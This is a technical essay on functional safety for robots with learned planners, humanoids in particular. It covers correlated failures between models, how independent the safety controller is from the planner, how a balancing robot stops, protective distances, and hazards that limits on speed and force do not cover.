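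Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of voting because one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program was about 173.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Majority voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model. This result matters for a manufacturer that uses the same coding agent to write the software for both safety channels, or for both the motion controller and the safety controller.

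### Do separately trained models fail on the same inputs?

Whether the two fail independently matters more when the safety function also contains a trained model, such as a person detector. The planner is itself a trained model, and the detector is needed when the planner fails to detect someone.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, compared 11 models that estimate distances from a single camera image. They counted a model as failing on an image if it placed fewer than half the pixels within about 25% of their true distance. On the two datasets where models most often failed together, the correlation between two models' failures was 0.23 and 0.24, even among images of the same scene. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's failure doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that both fail on exactly the same images. Ten of the 11 models use image encoders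 from the DINO family, which may explain part of the overlap.

On one of these datasets, which shows tabletops filmed from a robot arm, 99.5% of the shared errors placed surfaces too far away, which is the dangerous direction for a robot. On the ten tabletop images that every model got wrong, one of the best models overestimated the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 4. Most of the shared failures were on images of an empty table, with no familiar object to indicate the scale, so a robot in a cluttered workshop might do better.

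A rough calculation shows how much a correlation of this size could matter. Suppose the planner overlooks one person in 100 and a separate detector misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss one person in 100,000. With a correlation of 0.23, both miss about one in 1,400. The detector would then miss 7% of the people the planner overlooked, compared with 0.1% of people in general. The correlation comes from depth models on difficult scenes, so the true figure for a planner and a detector could be quite different. Whatever the figure is, a developer needs to know the detector's miss rate for the people the planner overlooks, rather than its average miss rate.

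Using models of different designs reduces the errors they share. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors in a driving simulator. Two detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15% of objects, whereas the best pairs from different families shared errors on about 7%. Five different detectors using the same camera were all wrong on about 4.4% of objects. If their errors had been independent, with each detector wrong about a fifth of the time, that figure would have been 0.03%. Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, and the errors common to all five views came to 9.7%. At least in this test, changing the model reduced shared errors more than moving the camera did.

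Using better models may not make the planner and the safety controller fail more independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. This evidence comes from exam questions rather than pictures of workers, but many planners start from pretrained models of this kind.

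A laser scanner with fixed rules largely avoids the problem because it wasn't trained on the planner's data. It has its own blind spots, but there is little reason for them to coincide with the planner's.

### What the planner and the safety controller share

Even a safety controller without any trained model can share parts, data and procedures with the planner. The table gives an example for each.

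| Shared item | One event that affects both | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts calculations on both sides while the motors keep running | Voltage monitors that trigger a stop |
| Clock | A slow clock delays both computers and the timer that should catch the delay | A watchdog with its own clock |
| Chip | A defect in the silicon damages both processors | A second chip |
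| Cooling | A blocked fan overheats both | A temperature limit that stops the robot early |
| Network | A failed switch cuts both off from the drives | Drives that stop when messages cease |
| Cameras | A smear on a lens hides the same worker from both | A different kind of sensor |
| Maps | An old map marks a walkway as closed to people | Safety functions that don't use the map |
| Calibration | A knock tilts a camera, so both place the worker 20 centimetres too far away | Regular checks against a fixed marker |
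| Configuration | Someone enters a payload of 5 kg instead of 15 kg | Separate entry and confirmation |
| Updates | One faulty package changes both programs | Separate releases |

For an arm on a pedestal, the total failure of a shared part is usually harmless. A complete power failure, for instance, closes the brakes. A partial failure is more dangerous because the motors may still be running.

The shared items in the lower half of the table are harder to deal with because no part has broken and both computers pass their self-tests. With the tilted camera, the planner moves the arm 20 centimetres closer to the worker than it should, and the safety controller, using the same wrong position, orders the stop 20 centimetres too late. Similarly, the wrong payload makes the motion controller brake the arm less accurately and the safety controller permit too high a speed.

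Software that monitors the planner can share even more with it. *WAtcher* (2026) compares several such monitors by what they need from the planner. SAFE reads the planner's internal features, while Code-as-Monitor needs nothing from it. Internal features can reveal uncertainty in the planner before the arm moves. But if the planner's image encoder has not registered a gloved hand, a monitor that reads the encoder's output is unlikely to detect it either. Such a monitor is better suited to preventing failed tasks than to protecting people.

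Robot designs are moving towards more shared hardware. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Paula Jones of the chipmaker Infineon says that carmakers have replaced many small computers with a central one, partly to allow software updates over the air, and that she sees the same happening in robots. A central computer is cheaper and easier to maintain, but it puts several of the items listed in the table in one housing.

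*Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards together as well as one at a time, because a shared failure can compromise several at once. For a robot, testers could block the fan, lower the supply voltage or tilt the camera while the planner is moving the arm, then check whether the arm still stops in time. Testing the safety controller alone on a bench would not reveal failures it shares with the planner.

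### A separate box, a separate chip or part of a chip

Manufacturers often describe a safety processor as "hardware-isolated", but the term covers quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What "hardware-isolated" means | What the two sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate box | The safety controller has its own housing, circuit boards and power supply | Mains power, network, sensors, settings |
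| Separate chip on the same board | It has its own processor and memory, and often its own clock | All of the above, plus the board, its power supply and its cooling |
| Safety processor on the same chip | It has its own area of silicon, and in good designs its own clock, power input and connections | All of the above, plus the silicon, the chip's package and any defect in its manufacture |

Independence is easiest to check when the safety controller is in a separate box, because an engineer can unplug the planner's computer and see whether the safety functions still work. But a separate box costs the most and adds weight and wiring, which matter in a mobile robot. It can also still depend on the main computer for data, as ABB's safety controller does for the robot's joint positions.

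Running the safety controller on a separate chip on the planner's board protects it against a crash or defect in the planner's processor, but not against a failed voltage regulator that feeds both chips or a coolant leak across the board.

When the safety processor is on the same chip as the planner, a problem on one side should not spread to the other, a goal engineers call freedom from interference. The planner's software must not be able to overwrite the safety processor's memory, block its connections or take its computing time. NVIDIA's safety processor is of this type, and the protections the company lists include firewalls on the chip's internal network and monitors for clock, voltage and temperature. These work well against misbehaving software. Heat is harder to isolate, because a planner that runs the graphics processor at full load also warms the silicon around the safety processor.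 The temperature monitor therefore has to stop the robot while the safety processor still works.

NVIDIA also offers virtual machines, but one processor fault can stop the planner and the safety programs together, so virtual machines do not provide hardware isolation.

In the most integrated layout that Texas Instruments describes, one of the safety controller's two channels is in the robot's central processor and the other is in its communication processor, with no extra safety chip. A single broken chip then disables only one channel. But ordinary software also runs on both chips, so the channels' independence depends on freedom from interference on each.

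Putting the safety processor on the planner's chip seems defensible for an arm that can stop by cutting its power, if a watchdog outside the chip can cut the power. Separate hardware solves less of the problem for a legged robot, because whether a stop is safe depends partly on how the planner was moving the robot. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) assumes this dependence in its model.

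### How a learned planner changes the demand rate

Even if the planner and the safety controller share nothing, the planner can also weaken the protection by creating more situations in which the safety controller has to act. A safety function's demand rate is how often it has to act. The scanner's demand rate depends on how often people reach into the bin, while the demand rate for limits on speed, position and force depends on the planner.

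A well-adjusted fixed program exceeds a limit only when something breaks, whereas a learned planner may exceed one several times an hour in normal work. The safety function has to act each time, and if it has failed since its last test, nothing else enforces the limit.

Category 2 designs are sensitive to this because their single channel relies on a test to find a fault before the next demand. Suppose a designer expects one demand an hour and runs a test every 36 seconds, which just meets the usual minimum of 100 tests per demand. If the channel fails at a random moment, the chance that a demand arrives before the next test is about 0.5%. If a new planner exceeds the speed limit once a minute, the tests are only 1.7 times as frequent as the demands, and the chance rises to about 25%. The unchanged hardware no longer meets the condition on which its performance level depends.

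To restore the ratio, the designer would have to run the test every 0.6 seconds. An electronic self-test can run that often, but a channel that has to open a relay would need the standard's alternative, a test at every demand. Category 3 works better with frequent demands because it has a second channel.

Frequent demands also wear out mechanical parts. Manufacturers specify a relay's life by its B10D, the number of cycles until 10% of such relays have failed dangerously (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*). A relay with a B10D of one million would reach one million cycles in 114 years if it switched once an hour, but in 1.9 years if it switched once a minute. Designers can avoid this wear by using electronic switching for routine stops.

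Software that keeps the robot away from its limits also lowers the demand rate. But if that software has no safety rating, the designer should not count on it when choosing the test interval, because demands could multiply within seconds if it crashes. Retraining the planner can also raise the demand rate, but less noticeably. It would be sensible for operators to record the stops per hour for each version of the planner, and to treat a sharp rise as both a productivity problem and a reason to recheck the safety functions.

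### Intruders as a common cause

The beta factor describes only accidental failures. An intruder who gains control of a robot's computers can deliberately interfere with the planner and the safety controller at the same time, and failure rates from data sheets don't measure how likely that is. Having two channels offers little protection against such an attack if both accept settings from the same engineering computer.

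Many safeguards against accidental errors do not work against deliberate attacks. Someone who knows how a checksum is calculated, for example, can attach a valid one to a false message. If the same password gives access to both the planner's software and the safety settings, someone who steals it can tamper with both, making the theft a common cause of failure.

Standards bodies have therefore added security to machine safety standards. Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 include cybersecurity requirements. *Sicherheit von Maschinen*, a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, lists security among the new or revised topics in ISO 13849-1. According to Lundteigen, the new rules in the EU Machinery Regulation also address security.

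The basic precautions against an intruder resemble those against other common causes of failure. The planner needs frequent updates and often a network connection, but the safety controller needs neither in daily operation. A manufacturer can give the safety controller separate accounts and separately signed updates, and require someone to turn a key on the robot before the controller's settings can change. An emergency stop wired directly to the safety controller also remains available if an intruder takes over the network. Removing any of these barriers for convenience, such as by using a single remote update for the whole robot, makes the planner and the safety controller a little less independent.

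## What counts as safe when a robot must balance?

An arm bolted to a pedestal is fail-passive, meaning that it stays safe with its power and computing off, so the safety controller can stop it by cutting the power. A two-legged robot falls if the safety controller cuts the power, because it has actively controlled stability and stays upright only while a controller keeps correcting its balance.

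The safe state for a biped is usually a balanced standstill, and the balance controller has to bring the robot to that state and keep it there. In many humanoids, the balance controller is also a trained model, separate from the planner and much faster. The safety controller can still work independently of the planner, but it depends on this second model to stop the robot safely.

### The physics of stopping on two legs

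If a robot 1.6 metres tall and weighing 60 kg, with its mass spread evenly, loses power and its joints lock, it topples like a rod hinged at the feet. From a tilt of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. Its head lands at √(3gL), or about 6.9 m/s, where L is the robot's height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The fall releases about 470 joules, whereas an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg, moving at the 0.54 m/s permitted for contact with a chest, carries about 2 joules. If the joints go limp instead, the robot crumples over a smaller area of floor, but its full weight still falls.

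Locked joints help a robot that is standing still with both feet on the ground. If its toes are 12 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, it stays up until something tilts it by about 8 degrees. A steady push of 54 N at shoulder height is enough to do that, so a worker who leaned on the robot could knock it over.

A walking robot can't simply freeze. With its feet fixed, the same robot tips forward if it slows at more than about 1.5 m/s², well below the 2.5 m/s² assumed for the arm in the distance examples. To stop faster, it has to step forward. In the simplest model of walking, the foot must land v√(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the walking speed and h is the height of the centre of mass. At 1 m/s, that is 29 centimetres. If the stop signal arrives while the leg is swinging, the robot has to finish the step first, so the stopping time depends on when the signal arrives.

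Balancing also changes which failures are safe and which are dangerous. A drive that shuts off for no reason counts as a safe failure on an arm, but in a biped's knee it can cause a fall. If each of 29 joint drives had this fault once in 100,000 hours, one robot would have it about every 3,400 hours, and a fleet of 500 would have it about every seven hours. A designer can add a second computer to tolerate a fault, but a second knee motor is much harder to fit.

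### Siemens' test of a certified cell around a humanoid

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026), four Siemens researchers call this problem the fail-passive gap. They built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, to find exactly where certification fails. The robot picks up and drops a one-inch cube in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side.

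When someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller outside the robot sends a stop message over a wireless link using the PROFIsafe safety protocol. A program on the robot's Linux computer receives the message and tells the balance controller to keep the robot standing still. The robot may move again only after an operator resets the system.

The researchers compared this chain with a standard Siemens emergency stop for an ordinary machine. The Siemens stop ends in two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches that cut the power.

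| Stage | Ordinary machine | PFH | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified button and light curtain |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified safety controller |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless message, ordinary computer and balance controller, with no established PFH |

The ordinary machine's total is 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, well within the limit for PL e, but nobody can calculate a total for the humanoid. A biped can't use the contactors, which are the simplest part of the ordinary chain. The program that receives the message follows an industrial programming standard, but it runs on a computer with no safety rating and passes the command to a proprietary balance controller whose faults nobody has quantified. The researchers therefore claim no performance level for the complete system. They also leave the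 robot's own lidar-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument because they have not established its reliability or independence.

The standing halt has been tentatively described as resembling a category 1 stop. While the motors stay on to keep the robot upright, the halt seems closer to category 2, in which a safety function normally cuts the power if a joint moves during the standstill. A balancing robot's joints move slightly all the time, so this function could cut the power and make the robot fall.

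### How long the humanoid takes to stop

Some of the times in the next table come from data sheets or settings, while others are measurements.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms normally, 192 ms at most |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
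| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The researchers add these up to a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but this holds only if the wireless link has its normal delay. A message can take up to 192 milliseconds before the watchdog reacts, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 metres in that time, so the light curtain would have to be at least that far from the robot, plus an allowance for a reaching arm or for the robot walking towards the curtain. This is a lot of space for a cell 3 metres long. The balance controller takes more than three-quarters of the 1.27 seconds.

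So far, the researchers have reported trials of one kind of stop. While the robot was moving, they broke the connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired link or halting the safety controller, testing each method three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

That is encouraging, because a lost connection is one of the likelier faults in a wireless system. But after 12 successes the failure probability could still be as high as 22%, by the same 95% bound as for a planner's test runs. The researchers also planned 20 to 30 trials each of someone entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or drops it. They leave the reliability results to a follow-up study. That study will also cover the stopping distance at different speeds, which a designer would need to place the light curtain properly.

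### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

In Sha's Simplex architecture, the system must always stay in states from which the fallback can recover. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, a March 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, applies this idea to the emergency stop. It defines V(x) as the probability that a robot, if it begins an emergency stop in state x, will reach a stable stance within a time limit without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit. A state is safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold.

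For the arm moving towards a wall, an engineer could calculate the corresponding set from the braking distance. A G1 with 29 joints, feet that leave the ground and a trained stopping controller is far too complicated for that. The researchers instead trained a neural network, the monitor, to estimate V(x):

1. They recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down.
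2. They copied moments from these recordings into a simulator, triggered the stop there and noted whether it succeeded.
3. They trained the monitor to predict the outcome from the robot's state.
4. They found the states where the monitor made its worst errors, ran more simulated stops from similar states in new recordings, and trained it again.

After 17 rounds, the monitor had learned from 7,339 simulated stops. Sampling the same recordings evenly took 12,564 stops to reach slightly better accuracy, so the method needed about 40% fewer simulated stops. The table below gives results for several versions of the monitor.

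| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 17 rounds | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, unusually high floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Five new recordings from the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

On the recordings from the real robot, the monitor missed about one in 17 unsafe states and raised a false alarm in three in ten safe states. "Unsafe" still means that a simulated stop failed, since the researchers did not let the real robot fall or collide to check.

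In the stoppability study, 28.7% of the states sampled evenly from simulated task runs were unsafe, meaning that a stop would fail. This is consistent with the 12 successful stops in the Siemens cell, because the researchers there were looking for toppling, while most failures in the stoppability study were collisions. The legs stood still, but the upper body hit something as the arms moved to their stopping posture. The stopping controller had learned to reach that posture from anywhere but had no information about the conveyor.

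The monitor has therefore mostly learned where the arms would hit things, and there is less evidence that it can predict falls. The friction test suggests a weakness in predicting them. On a floor with more grip, where the feet stop abruptly and the body tips over them, the share of unsafe states the monitor missed rose from 11% to 25%.

### A learned monitor guarding a learned stop

The researchers argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction required for SIL 2, but they use the wrong scale. IEC 61508 accepts up to one failure in 100 demands at SIL 2 only for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year. A robot that picks objects off a conveyor all day enters unsafe states far more often. If it did so once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, the monitor would miss one about every 160 hours. For a function in frequent use, SIL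 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. A SIL also requires evidence about the hardware and the development process, which a classification score can't provide.

Engineers added a safety controller so that nobody would have to trust a trained model, but on this robot the controller would need one trained model to carry out the stop and another to predict whether the stop will work.

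If a person steps in front of the robot while it is in an unsafe state, either stopping or carrying on may cause a collision or a fall. The monitor is meant to prevent this by triggering a stop before the robot enters such a state, but with false alarms in 30% of safe states, the robot would get little done.

The monitor seems more useful during development. Engineers can use a map of the unsafe states to decide where to move the conveyor or which arm postures to forbid, and the paper proposes using the failures to improve the stopping controller. The monitor doesn't need a safety rating for these uses, because engineers can test the improved stop directly.

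### Agility's safety controllers for Digit

Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot fell when they lost contact with their external safety controller. A receiver normally goes to its safe state when safety messages stop arriving, but this protects people only if that state is safe. The G1 in the Siemens cell also had an external controller, but it stayed upright because losing the connection made it stop and remain standing.

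Agility Robotics later added an onboard safety controller to Digit, a dedicated industrial computer called a PLC. Digit carries out its category 1 stop on command and when it loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. With the controller on board, the stop no longer depended on a wireless link, but it still needed working balance software, and Digit stayed behind barriers.

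Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The robot is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kg and can carry 22.7 kg, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report. When its sensors detect someone nearby, it moves out of the way, stops or squats. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

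Kneeling is a sensible response. A robot of that size would release about 1,100 joules if it fell from standing upright, if its mass were spread evenly. Halving the height of its centre of mass would halve that figure. A kneeling robot also has more of its body on the floor, and if it can hold the posture with its motors off, it has reached a fail-passive state. The safety controller could then cut the power, as it would for an arm. Safety still depends on Digit's balance controller while the robot lowers itself, but only for perhaps a second or two.

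An interview with Agility in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes the idea of a robot powering off parts of itself when it recognises a person. Cutting power to the arms while the legs keep balancing would remove some hazards without causing a fall. However, a limp arm may drop its load, and the balance controller would have to cope with the sudden change in weight.

### Hardware or software in Digit 5

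Reporters describe Digit 5's safety control differently. 凤凰网 reports that Agility has put an independent safety controller inside the robot, and Koetsier (2026) uses the same term in *Agility Launches Digit 5*. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, attributes the robot's response to a "software-based safety control mechanism".

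These descriptions are compatible, because a safety controller is a computer that runs software. Its independence depends on the hardware that runs that software. Digit's previous generation had a separate PLC. If Digit 5 still has one, a fault in IGX Thor, the NVIDIA computer that detects people, would not disable the stop. If IGX Thor's own safety processor has replaced the PLC, one fault in the chip could affect both people detection and the stop. "Independent" could describe either design, so a buyer should ask Agility which one it uses.

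Nobody outside Agility will be able to test the result for some months. 凤凰网 reports that Agility plans early access in the first half of 2027 and sales from the end of that year. Earlier Digits have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if none had fallen, that would show only that they fall less than about once in 22,000 hours, and those robots had different legs from the new one.

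### FORT's stop from outside the robot

Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics, which makes wireless safety equipment. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes two additions for Digit 5, a handheld pendant for stopping the robot and systems that give it information from beyond its own sensors. FORT had already joined NVIDIA's Halos programme in June, when it announced an application that uses external sensors to control how robots behave (FORT Robotics, 2026).

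External sensors can detect a person before they come round a corner. This early warning helps a biped more than an arm, because the biped needs time to finish its step and kneel. The pendant helps with problems that a bystander notices and the robot doesn't, such as a slipping load, but it is too slow for most other problems. If someone takes a second to react and press the button, a robot walking at 1 m/s travels a metre before it begins to stop.

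FORT also sells a wearable stop button that, according to FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro*, sends SIL 3-certified commands. As in the Siemens cell, the rating covers the command but not the robot's balance. Robots in a large fleet also share the wireless link. If 500 robots respond to a lost signal by kneeling, a failed access point could block every aisle in its range, which is inconvenient but much better than having them all fall over.

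### Adding a fall zone to the protective distance

The standard distance formula assumes that the robot stays where it stops. Synapticon, which makes motor drives for robots, adds a term for the fall zone, the area the robot could hit if it toppled. The simplest value for this term is the robot's height, since nobody can be sure which way it will fall.

In this example, a 1.6-metre robot walks at 1.0 m/s towards a person walking at 1.6 m/s. The robot reacts within 0.15 seconds and then slows evenly to a balanced standstill in one second, the slowest stop in the Siemens table. The intrusion allowance is 0.25 metres, as in the earlier example with an arm.

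| Contribution | Distance |
|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.84 m |
| Robot's travel before slowing | 0.15 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.50 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.25 m |
| Fall zone | 1.60 m |
| Total | 4.34 m |

The arm in the earlier example needed 1.48 metres at the same speed. Slow stopping accounts for more than a metre of the difference, and the fall zone for the rest.

Even this total may be too small. The robot takes about 1.2 seconds to fall, and a person who keeps walking covers another 1.9 metres in that time, which would bring the distance to about 6.3 metres. A robot also reaches further than its height if its arms are above its head or it is holding a long object. But most people would step back from a robot that was toppling towards them, so adding the whole 1.9 metres is very cautious.

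Kneeling does not shorten the distance in this calculation. Kneeling to a height of 1 metre shrinks the fall zone by 0.6 metres, but if it takes a second longer than stopping upright, the person walks 1.6 metres further. Kneeling is most useful once the robot has stopped. While the robot stands, the fall zone alone keeps everyone at least 1.6 metres away, so nobody could hand it a part or walk past it in a narrow aisle. After it has knelt and switched off its motors, people can come close.

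### ISO 25785-1 and the IEEE study group

The planned standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This includes four-legged robots and self-balancing robots on two wheels. The word "humanoid" was left out of the title on purpose. In Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Melonie Wise, then at Agility, explains that people disagree about whether a humanoid needs legs or two arms.

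In June 2026, the document was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting the committee's members on it (stage 30.20). A draft at this stage can still change a great deal, and a public enquiry normally follows before publication. Part 1 covers the robot itself. A separate Part 2, for those who install robots in a particular workplace, is to follow later.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover homes or robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The standard could therefore exclude a humanoid that a person steers remotely, for instance to collect training data for a planner, even though the robot would fall just as hard. The draft also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

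An IEEE study group on humanoids reported in 2025 that the field lacks agreed stability metrics and test methods for robots that balance actively, and it recommended developing them. Without these, two manufacturers can both call a stop "safe" after testing on different floors, with different loads and at different points in the robot's step.

A good test would be large but possible. If people or sensors trigger a stop once an hour, showing PL d with 95% confidence takes about three million stops without a failure. A hundred robots that each stopped once a minute would need three weeks. The testers would have to vary the floor, the load and the point in the step when the stop is triggered, and repeat the test whenever the manufacturer retrained the balance controller. Simulation would reduce the work, but the friction results show that tests on a simulated floor can miss the falls that matter.

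### The case for keeping barriers

A fence works without detecting anyone and doesn't depend on the balance controller. If it is strong enough, or far enough from the robot, it also protects people if the robot falls. It solves most of the stopping problem too, because its gate can stay locked until the robot has knelt and a safety function has confirmed that the motors are off. The robot can take as long as it needs to kneel, and the last step is an ordinary power cut that engineers can certify.

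Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. A large warehouse might have the space, but the walls would block its aisles and confine each robot to one station, which gives up much of the advantage of having legs. People also have to enter the enclosures sometimes, for instance to lift a fallen robot.

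His objection is good, but it is about cost and usefulness and gives no reason to think an unfenced biped is safe. Barriers also don't have to surround each robot. A warehouse could reserve whole aisles for robots, or let them walk freely only at night, and a fleet working there would produce the evidence about falls that manufacturers now lack.

### The case for wheels

The other solution is to choose a body that doesn't need to balance. A robot is statically stable if its centre of mass stays above the area between its wheels or feet, so it remains upright with the power off. A robot with two arms on a wide, heavy base can do much of what a humanoid does, and the safety controller can stop it by braking and cutting the power. Claims Journal's report also describes legged humanoids as less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels, and as a bigger safety risk.

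Supporters of legged robots reply that factories and warehouses contain steps, kerbs and narrow gaps. 凤凰网 reports that Digit 5's dimensions suit the shelves, aisles and workstations people already use, so customers don't have to rebuild their sites. A base wide enough to keep a robot stable may not fit in these spaces, especially if the robot has to lift heavy loads to high shelves.

Wheeled robots can tip over too. Suppose a 100 kg robot has a base 60 centimetres long and its centre of mass is 60 centimetres up, above the middle of the base. It can brake at up to 4.9 m/s² before it tips. If it holds a 20 kg box two metres up and half a metre in front of its centre, the limit drops to 2.6 m/s². The designer therefore has to limit the robot's speed for the highest and heaviest load, but can calculate that limit from known quantities without relying on a trained model.

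Wheels are safer on a flat floor, and most of the jobs Agility lists for Digit 5, such as loading machines and sorting parts, seem possible without legs. Legs are easier to justify where a robot has to climb. Even there, a designer could let the robot walk only when nobody is near, and have it kneel and lock its joints before working beside people.

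## Do limits on speed, distance and force cover the harms of general-purpose work?

A robot with a stable base, good sensors and a reliable stop can still injure someone if its limits don't cover the hazard. Those limits come from a risk assessment of one application. For the arm at the bin, the designer knew the gripper, the parts, the cell layout and the workers' training, and chose the limits to suit them. With a general-purpose robot, a user can change the tool, the object and the place with a new instruction.

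Suppose a worker tells the arm at the bin to clear broken glass off the conveyor. The contact limits are still the ones the engineer set for rounded plastic parts. Changing one of those limits would require a new risk assessment, but the controller doesn't prompt one when someone types a new instruction.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of the IEEE study group on humanoids, describes existing standards as mostly assuming isolated cells or highly structured service jobs, whereas humanoids are generalists meant for untrained users and for places not designed for automation.

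Assessing every combination separately is impractical. Fifty objects, twenty places and ten tasks make 10,000 applications, which would take one engineer about 45 years at one day each. Designers can often assess the worst case instead. This works for weight, though the robot has to move somewhat more slowly, but it works badly for sharpness. If the worst case is a blade, hardly any contact force is acceptable, so the robot would have to avoid all contact even when folding towels.

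### Boiling water, a blade and a stair

In the first example, a robot carries an open pan of boiling water through a kitchen at 0.25 m/s, the reduced speed for industrial arms. A child runs in, and the safety controller brakes the robot at 2.5 m/s², stopping it before the child arrives. The water keeps moving and, in a pan 24 centimetres wide, would rise by roughly 3 centimetres at the front edge. If the pan were nearly full, water would spill in the child's path. The protective stop would cause this spill even though the robot stayed within every limit on speed, distance and force.

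To prevent this, the safety controller would have to detect that the pan is open, how full it is and how hot the water is. Temperature is the easiest to measure, because an infrared sensor in the gripper can do it without a trained model. A fixed rule could then make the robot brake more gently whenever it holds something hot. With braking at 0.5 m/s², the water would rise by about 1 centimetre, and the robot would need 5 centimetres more to stop. The rule would fail for an insulated jug, because its outside stays cool.

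A force limit does not protect people from a blade. Suppose the tip of a kitchen knife touches someone's forearm with 10 N of force, about the weight of a litre of water. ISO/TS 15066 allows 160 N on a clamped forearm, and 10 N is less than the 25 N tolerance of the UR20's force limit, so the controller might not register the contact. If the tip covers one square millimetre, the pressure is 1,000 N/cm², and a sharp tip can break the skin.

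The distance rule protects people from a blade if the controller adds the blade's length to the arm's reach and never allows contact. To do this, the controller needs data on whether the robot is holding a blade, how long the blade is and which way it points. In a factory, the designer can supply most of this data by letting the robot use only tools with an electronic code in the handle. Household objects such as kitchen knives and tin lids have no such code.

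Harm from an object left on a stair is harder still to prevent. Suppose a robot tidying a hallway puts a toy on a step, and an hour later someone trips over it. By then the robot may be charging in another room, so no limit on its motion can help. The controller would have had to intervene when the gripper opened, which would require recognizing the surface as a step and predicting that people would use the stairs before anyone moved the toy.

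Here too, a fixed rule could prevent some of the harm. If a map marks the stairs and the robot can reliably locate itself, the controller can keep the gripper closed there. But the robot then couldn't hand anything to a person standing on the stairs. The designer would also need separate rules for a box in front of a fire exit, pills within a child's reach and a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a cooker, and could never list every such hazard.

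Such harms are common in homes even without robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites US National Safety Council figures showing nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Robots may add crushing and blows to these causes, but limits on a robot's speed and force would do little to prevent most of the existing ones.

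### When the task requires contact

Some useful tasks cannot be done within the limits. Prather and Keller give the example of helping an elderly person out of bed, which they place beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. A 70 kg person weighs 687 N, so if a robot lifts them with one arm behind the back and the other under the thighs, each arm carries about 343 N. ISO/TS 15066 allows 220 N for lasting contact with the thigh. The lift need not hurt, though, because the pressure is only a little above 1 N/cm² if the load on each arm spreads over 300 cm².

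Stopping is also unsafe while a robot is lifting a patient. The robot may drop the patient if it loses power, and if it freezes, the patient is left hanging until help arrives.

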